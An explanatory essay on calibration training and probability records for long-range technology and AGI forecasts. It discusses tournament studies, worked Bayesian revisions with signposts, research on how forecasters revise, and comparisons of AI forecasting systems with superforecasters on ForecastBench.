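Forecasters in the tournament had to give every possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities had to add up to 100%. In 2010, Haran, Moore and Morewedge had studied a version of this method for estimating quantities. It divides all the possible values into intervals and asks for the probability of each, instead of asking for a 90% range. Anyone who wants a range can calculate it from the answers.

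Suppose a forecaster expects a technology to arrive between 2030 and 2044, and would call that a 90% range. Starting from 2027, they fill in the following table.

| When the technology arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 10% |
| 2030–2034 | 25% |
| 2035–2039 | 20% |
| 2040–2049 | 20% |
| 2050–2074 | 15% |
| 2075 or later, or never | 10% |

If we split the probability for the 2040s evenly, the forecaster's own probabilities give 25 + 20 + 10, or 55%, to the years from 2030 to 2044. The forecaster would have called this range 90% certain. A real 90% range leaves out 5% at each end, so it starts in the middle of 2028. Its upper limit falls somewhere in "2075 or later, or never", so the range has no definite end.

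Moore and colleagues cite the 2010 work as evidence that this way of asking produces better-calibrated confidence, which for a range means less overprecision. This is probably because people have to consider outcomes they would otherwise have left out. Requiring the probabilities to total 100% also prevents the error Tetlock's experts made when the probabilities they gave their scenarios added up to 158%.

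The method doesn't guarantee a wide enough range, though. In experiments by Soll and colleagues, people spread probability over all the possible outcomes and were still too certain. The choice of intervals can also affect the answer. Six rows for the 2030s and one for everything later may lead someone to put more probability in the 2030s, for the same reason that a longer list of causes makes an event seem more likely. A forecaster can check for this by filling in the table twice with different intervals and comparing the totals.

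### From trivia to technology

The value of calibration training for technology forecasts depends on whether people can apply what they learn to a new subject. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees did modestly better on several related tasks and no better on two others. The intelligence analysts' improvement didn't even carry over between two kinds of question about the same cities.

Other studies are more encouraging. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) tested an app on 153 business students, who made 52 forecasts of college football games over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes with the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. The researchers think this shows that generic training can carry over to a particular subject. But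 they call the study exploratory, and they matched students on only some characteristics, so other differences might explain part of the result. The tournament is better evidence of transfer, because an hour of general lessons improved forecasts on subjects from elections to nuclear tests.

Advice about method may transfer better than a sense of what number to give. In the tournament's fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which lessons they had used. The forecasts they marked as using comparable cases had the best scores. This doesn't prove that the comparisons caused the accuracy, because people may have used them mainly on easier questions, where good ones were available. Comparable cases also don't help much in forecasting an intelligence explosion, because people disagree about which cases are comparable.

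Trivia also differs from technology in two ways that could matter. Uncertainty about a trivia answer comes only from missing knowledge, while the arrival of a technology also depends on chance. A trainee's mistakes on 20 unrelated facts also tend to cancel out, but a change in one trend can make forecasts about AI all fail together. Wider ranges would have made the superforecasters' misses on AI less severe, but practicing trivia would not have helped them foresee that AI was about to improve faster.

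Training also won't help people who don't want to be accurate. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Tetlock told a conference in June that prominent experts have little reason to give explicit numbers, because the best they can do is tie and they risk losing status if they are wrong. They can instead say "a distinct possibility", which might mean anything from 20% to 80%. The volunteers in the tournament had little to gain from a bold claim, so their results may not apply to an expert who sells books or a company raising money.

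### Questions that take years

None of these experiments tested training on questions that take years to resolve. The tournament questions were open for 114 days on average and 549 days at most. The football games were all played within one season, and the trivia questions already had answers. So brief training can improve forecasts of events several months away, but we don't know whether it improves forecasts of what will exist in 2040.

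Long-range forecasters may need calibration training more than short-range ones do. Moore and colleagues report that the experts in Tetlock's earlier study were more than 20 percentage points overconfident when they forecast long-term outcomes in their own fields, but only about three points when they forecast short-term outcomes in other people's. These groups also differ in expertise, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the time horizon. Still, it suggests that forecasters who are well calibrated over a few months may not be over decades.

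Long-range forecasters also can't learn from their mistakes in time. Someone who makes two ten-year forecasts a year needs ten years to make 20 forecasts and another ten to see the last result. Their score sheet will then be as imprecise as the one with 11 correct ranges. Someone who forecasts only the arrival of AGI will get at most one result in their lifetime.

Forecasters could practice on nearer milestones instead, but these may not bear on the question people care about. After the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, its organizers brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the problem and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential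 risks*, Karger, one of the organizers, says learning the answer to the best question they found would be expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap.

Tetlock told the same conference that it was "strange to spend so much time" improving human judgement when AI may soon forecast as well as the best people or better. If it does, organizations may eventually have less use for training courses. But an AI system that forecasts the distant future would have as few results to learn from as people do, and its calibration would be just as hard to check.

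Researchers could test whether training helps with longer-range forecasts. They could train a random half of a tournament's participants, ask everyone about events five and ten years away, and compare the two groups' scores once the outcomes are known. The questions would have to cover many unrelated subjects, so that one surprise couldn't decide the result.

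## Whether recording and revising probabilities keeps forecasts in proportion

Someone who forecasts the arrival of AGI may wait decades for the result. In the meantime, they can write down what they expect and what evidence would change their mind, then check whether they do change it when that evidence appears. Such a record makes exaggeration and one-sided drift easier to spot. It's harder to show that keeping one makes long-range forecasts more accurate, because the best evidence comes from questions that resolved within months.

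### What goes into a record

A forecast needs a number and a deadline before anyone can check it. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes how forecasters excuse themselves when events go against them, by saying that they were almost right or that they will be right eventually. The table shows an invented record, begun on 1 January 2027, that rules out both excuses.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
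| Question, test and deadline | Will most members of a named expert panel agree, before 1 January 2032, that AI meets a definition of AGI written down today? |
| Base rate | 10%, because one in ten comparable technologies arrived within five years of such a forecast |
| Probability and reasons | 20%, because AI has been improving faster than most of those technologies did |
| Signpost | By the end of 2027, an independent evaluator reports that an AI system completes month-long software projects at least 80% of the time |
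| Chance of the signpost | 80% if the answer to the main question is yes, 40% if it is no |
| Revisions | The date of each change, the new probability and the reason |
| Score | A Brier score for the signpost at the end of 2027, and one for the main question when it resolves |

The forecaster records the base rate before their own reasons because someone who starts with the reasons can easily find a reference class that fits them. The forecaster also records how likely the signpost is if the predicted event is going to happen and how likely it is if not, because a sign that is 80% likely either way gives no reason to revise the forecast.

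Forecasters can keep careful records and still ask the wrong question. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer maker who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They didn't seriously consider whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, so even an accurate forecast wouldn't have helped them. Harvard Kennedy School reports that Karger, at the June conference where Tetlock spoke, advised researchers to start from the questions policymakers care about.

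### Working through one revision

The forecaster in the example starts at 20%. The total chance of seeing the signpost is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16 + 0.32 = 0.48.

Of that 48%, 16 points come from futures in which AGI arrives in time. If the signpost appears, the forecast should therefore rise to 0.16/0.48, or 33%. The chance of not seeing it is 52%, of which only 4 points (0.2 × 0.2) come from futures with AGI in time. If it doesn't appear, the forecast should fall to 0.04/0.52, or about 8%. Weighted by their chances, the two new forecasts average

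0.48 × 33.3% + 0.52 × 7.7% = 16% + 4% = 20%.

The average of the two possible revised forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, equals the starting forecast, as it should for anyone who uses evidence well. So a forecaster who would raise the forecast to 33% on seeing the signpost must also be willing to lower it to 8% if the signpost doesn't appear. The downward revision is easy to forget because a system that passes a famous test makes the news, but a deadline that goes by without a system passing usually doesn't.

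The error grows quickly. Suppose the forecaster chooses five signposts with the same probabilities, and they are independent once we know whether AGI will arrive in time. Each one that appears doubles the odds, and each one that fails to appear divides them by three.

| Signposts seen, out of five | Correct forecast | Forecast that ignores missing signposts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 33% |
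| 2 | 4% | 50% |
| 3 | 18% | 67% |
| 4 | 57% | 80% |
| 5 | 89% | 89% |

If AGI is not going to arrive in time, two of the five signposts will appear on average. With two, the one-sided forecaster will be at 50%, when the right answer is 4%. Even three should lower the forecast slightly from where it started.

This calculation depends on the 80% and 40% figures, which are judgements. If the signpost had a 60% chance of appearing without AGI, rather than 40%, seeing it would raise the forecast only to 25%. Writing the figures down beforehand prevents the forecaster from deciding afterwards that a result they liked was strong evidence, though the figures may still be wrong.

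The forecast should also change when nothing happens. If AGI has the same chance of arriving in each of the five years, given that it hasn't already arrived, two years in which nothing happens should lower the forecast from 20% to 12.5%. Forecasts for a question with a deadline will usually decline slowly like this, balanced by a small chance of a jump to 100%. The next change will therefore probably be a fall, even though the average change is zero, so a steady fall in someone's forecasts doesn't prove that they are slow to learn.

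### A marker for 2028

In mid-2025, Valentine, a member of the forum LessWrong, proposed that people who fear AI will destroy humanity should pause and reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 felt "basically like it does today". In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine suggests that some of the fear has emotional causes that have little to do with AI. If so, the danger would keep seeming to grow whether or not it did, and a date chosen beforehand would help people notice if this was happening.

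Valentine admitted not knowing how to define "basically like it does today", which makes the marker hard to use. Harford mentions the recent use of AI to hack Hugging Face's servers. A worried person could cite the hack as proof that the situation has changed since 2025, while a sceptic could answer that Valentine predicted constant new alarms.

Other readers objected to the date. One commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* said that most people they knew with reasonably short timelines thought AGI was most likely to come between 2032 and 2037. These people already expected an uneventful 2028, so seeing one shouldn't change their minds much. Another reader thought 2032 or 2034 would be a better date, because the growth of computing power should have slowed by then. One reader eventually concluded that Valentine had given up the proposal.

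How much forecasters should revise their probabilities if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027 depends on their original forecasts. Scott Alexander gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2034. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, his probability for 2034 should fall to 25/75, or 33%. Someone who gave it only 5% by 2027, and the same 50% by 2034, should fall to 45/95, or 47%. The end of 2027 is therefore a useful test for Alexander but almost useless for the other person, so each forecaster needs to choose their own test.

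### Small steps

People in forecasting tournaments can revise their forecasts at any time, so researchers can compare how people revise with how accurate they are. In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied 515 people who worked alone in the Good Judgment Project's tournament. The questions were about world events and typically stayed open for about three months. The average person made two forecasts per question and changed their forecast by 20 percentage points when they revised it.

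The researchers measured people's habits on half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half, so that luck on one question couldn't affect both measures. They then grouped people by whether they made more or fewer than 1.6 forecasts per question and whether their average revision was larger or smaller than 19 points.

| How people revised | Brier score (0 to 2, lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
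|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom, by a lot | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Often, by a lot | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Seldom, by a little | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Often, by a little | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

People who revised their forecasts often and in small steps did best. Better calibration accounts for only 0.021 of the 0.140 gap between their Brier score and the worst group's. The rest comes from resolution, which means they were much better at telling which events would happen, not simply more cautious.

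People who made small revisions were more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. They scored higher on tests of reasoning but didn't click on more news links than others. People who made frequent revisions started out no more accurate than others but pulled ahead later. They also read more news, which probably helped.

Advice to make smaller revisions would have made these forecasters less accurate. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts as if each revision had been 30% smaller, the Brier scores of the final forecasts got up to 4% worse. Revisions that were 20–30% larger would have improved the scores by 0.3%. About 65% of participants would have gained from larger revisions and 25% from smaller ones.

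Yet when the researchers applied the excess-movement test to forecasts from the same tournament, they found too much movement on average. Only the people who made small changes moved by about the right amount. The two results are compatible because the recalculation scored only people's final forecasts, while the excess-movement test counts every change along the way. Suppose the evidence justifies moving from 30% to 40%, but somebody goes from 30% to 60% and then back to 35%. They have moved too much in total, but their final forecast is still too low.

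The tournament provides some evidence about cause and effect, because the researchers randomly assigned people to an hour of training. Trained people revised their forecasts by 19 points on average, compared with 22 for the others, and were more accurate. The researchers estimated that the smaller revisions accounted for 29% of the improvement, though anything from 9% to 55% would fit the data. But they did not randomly assign the size of the revisions. The training taught people to start from base rates, which could have made their first forecasts better and their later revisions smaller. If so, the training caused both the greater accuracy and the smaller revisions, and the size of the revisions contributed little to the accuracy.

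Small revisions also suit some subjects better than others. Atanasov and colleagues note that in clinical trials of drugs, most of the information comes from a few important results. AI may be similar if a single new model or evaluation settles a question. In the worked example, the right revision is about 13 points up or 12 points down. A forecaster who moved only five points because good forecasters make small revisions would be ignoring evidence.

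Regularly reviewing forecasts isn't enough if the review changes nothing. People who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate than those who seldom did. When a question has a deadline, entering the same number month after month often means the forecaster has forgotten to account for the time that has passed.

### Hearing the other side

Forecasting tournaments may also moderate participants' political views. The psychologists Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes recruited people for a tournament about American politics, then randomly assigned some of them to a comparison group that made no forecasts. One question was whether President Trump would announce in his first 100 days that the United States was leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement (Harford, 2018, *Why good forecasters become better people*). By the end, the forecasters had more moderate views on several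 areas of policy and attributed more moderate views to their opponents.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, says that the tournament lasted two years and that the people who took an active part were the ones with more moderate views. If the comparison left out people who joined and then lost interest, some of the difference may come from who stayed. Moderate politics also doesn't guarantee accurate forecasting, since a person can think better of their opponents and still be far too sure that AGI will arrive next year.

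The three psychologists think tournaments work like several other exercises that make people humbler about what they know. The abstract of their paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), mentions exploring other points of view, testing one's understanding of cause and effect, and answering to an audience whose opinions are hard to guess. Harford describes research in which people tried to explain how a flush toilet works and found that they couldn't. When people tried to explain how a health care law works, some became more moderate about it. A technology forecaster could try to explain, step by step, how today's AI would come to do a surgeon's job, or what exactly would stop it.

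Harford also says that thinking about alternative scenarios reduces overconfidence, but in the studies described earlier, Tetlock's scenario exercise distorted experts' probabilities, and Newby-Clark and colleagues' participants stayed optimistic after imagining a task going badly. The calibration course for intelligence analysts taught the premortem with several other techniques, so we can't tell from its results how much imagining failure helped. A forecaster who considers alternative scenarios should write down the best reason for the opposite view, revise the forecast if the reason is new, and then check that the probabilities still total 100%.

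Other people's arguments don't reliably help either. Chen (2023), in *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, analysed forecasts by 518 members of the public about subjects such as poverty and carbon dioxide levels. After making their forecasts, participants saw answers from five supposed teammates, which Chen had adapted from experts' real answers. They were randomly assigned to see either five similar views or five different ones. Which set they saw made no reliable difference to the accuracy of their one-year forecasts. But the exercise took at most 90 minutes, so people had little time to think about what they read.

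The adversarial collaboration on AI risk described earlier gave worried people and sceptics far more time. But even learning the answer to the best question they found about the years before 2030 would be expected to narrow the gap between the worried group's forecast of 25% and the sceptics' 0.1% by only about one percentage point.

Arithmetic shows why such questions are hard to find. Suppose both sides agree that a certain warning sign has a 60% chance of appearing before 2030 if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, and a 20% chance if it isn't.

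| | Worried person | Sceptic | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 25% | 0.1% | 24.9 |
| The sign appears | 50% | 0.3% | 49.7 |
| The sign doesn't appear | 14.3% | 0.05% | 14.2 |

If the sign appears, the gap doubles, even though the two agree on what the sign means and both revise their probabilities correctly. The worried person thinks the sign has a 30% chance of appearing, so they expect the gap to stay at about 24.9 points on average. The sceptic gives the sign a 20% chance and expects the gap to shrink to about 21 points, mostly because they expect the worried person's probability to fall.

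The sign triples both people's odds, so the ratio between their odds stays the same. The sceptic would need to see seven independent signs of this strength before thinking a catastrophe more likely than not. The two people disagree because of what they believed before they looked for signs, and a record of signposts can make this clear without resolving the disagreement.

### AI forecasters as an outside check

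A forecaster who doesn't trust their own judgement could compare it with an AI system's. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its forecasting test. Half the test's questions are generated by computer from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and the other half come from forecasting websites and prediction markets. On the second half, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

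"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". Cassi's result had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to one side about 41% of the time. This is not evidence of a difference, but it does not rule out a small one. The institute concluded that the results fit parity better than superiority.

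A week later, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024 and rarely revised them, while the AI systems kept improving. It also objected that they had worked mostly alone. Superforecasters usually work in teams, which are more accurate. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the institute had also warned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

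Good Judgment's other objection is that on questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench shows all forecasters, including the human superforecasters, the market's current price, and an AI system can do well by copying it. This objection matters more to somebody who wants an independent opinion. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions.

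In *The Copier Line* (2026), a writer who uses the name Dominus checked how much forecasters added to the market price. Of 527 entries, nearly all from AI systems, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both seemed to do better. But with so many entries, luck alone would probably make about two look that good, so Dominus concludes that nobody has clearly beaten the market. The test is somewhat harsh, because it scores forecasters against a price ten days newer than the one they saw.

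Dominus also reports how the institute's own, simpler AI forecasters scored with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. The best systems may do much better without a price than these did, but a high score on this test doesn't show that a system can forecast something like an AI catastrophe, which has no good market price to start from.

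The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, the project involving Tetlock, uses AI forecasters on such questions anyway. It gives an 8.5% chance that a catastrophe of any kind kills about a tenth of humanity by 2050. It puts the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe below 5%, so other causes must account for more than 3.5 percentage points. Harford wonders whether exchanging numbers like these is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI or to avoid one.

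An AI forecast may be more useful for catching mistakes than for settling the answer. The forecaster should ask for it without revealing their own number, since a system that copies market prices may copy the forecaster's number too. Agreement between the two forecasts is only weak evidence that they are right, because AI systems learn from many of the same published arguments that people read. The forecaster in the example could write an AI system's probability for the 2027 signpost next to their own 48%, and score both at the end of that year.
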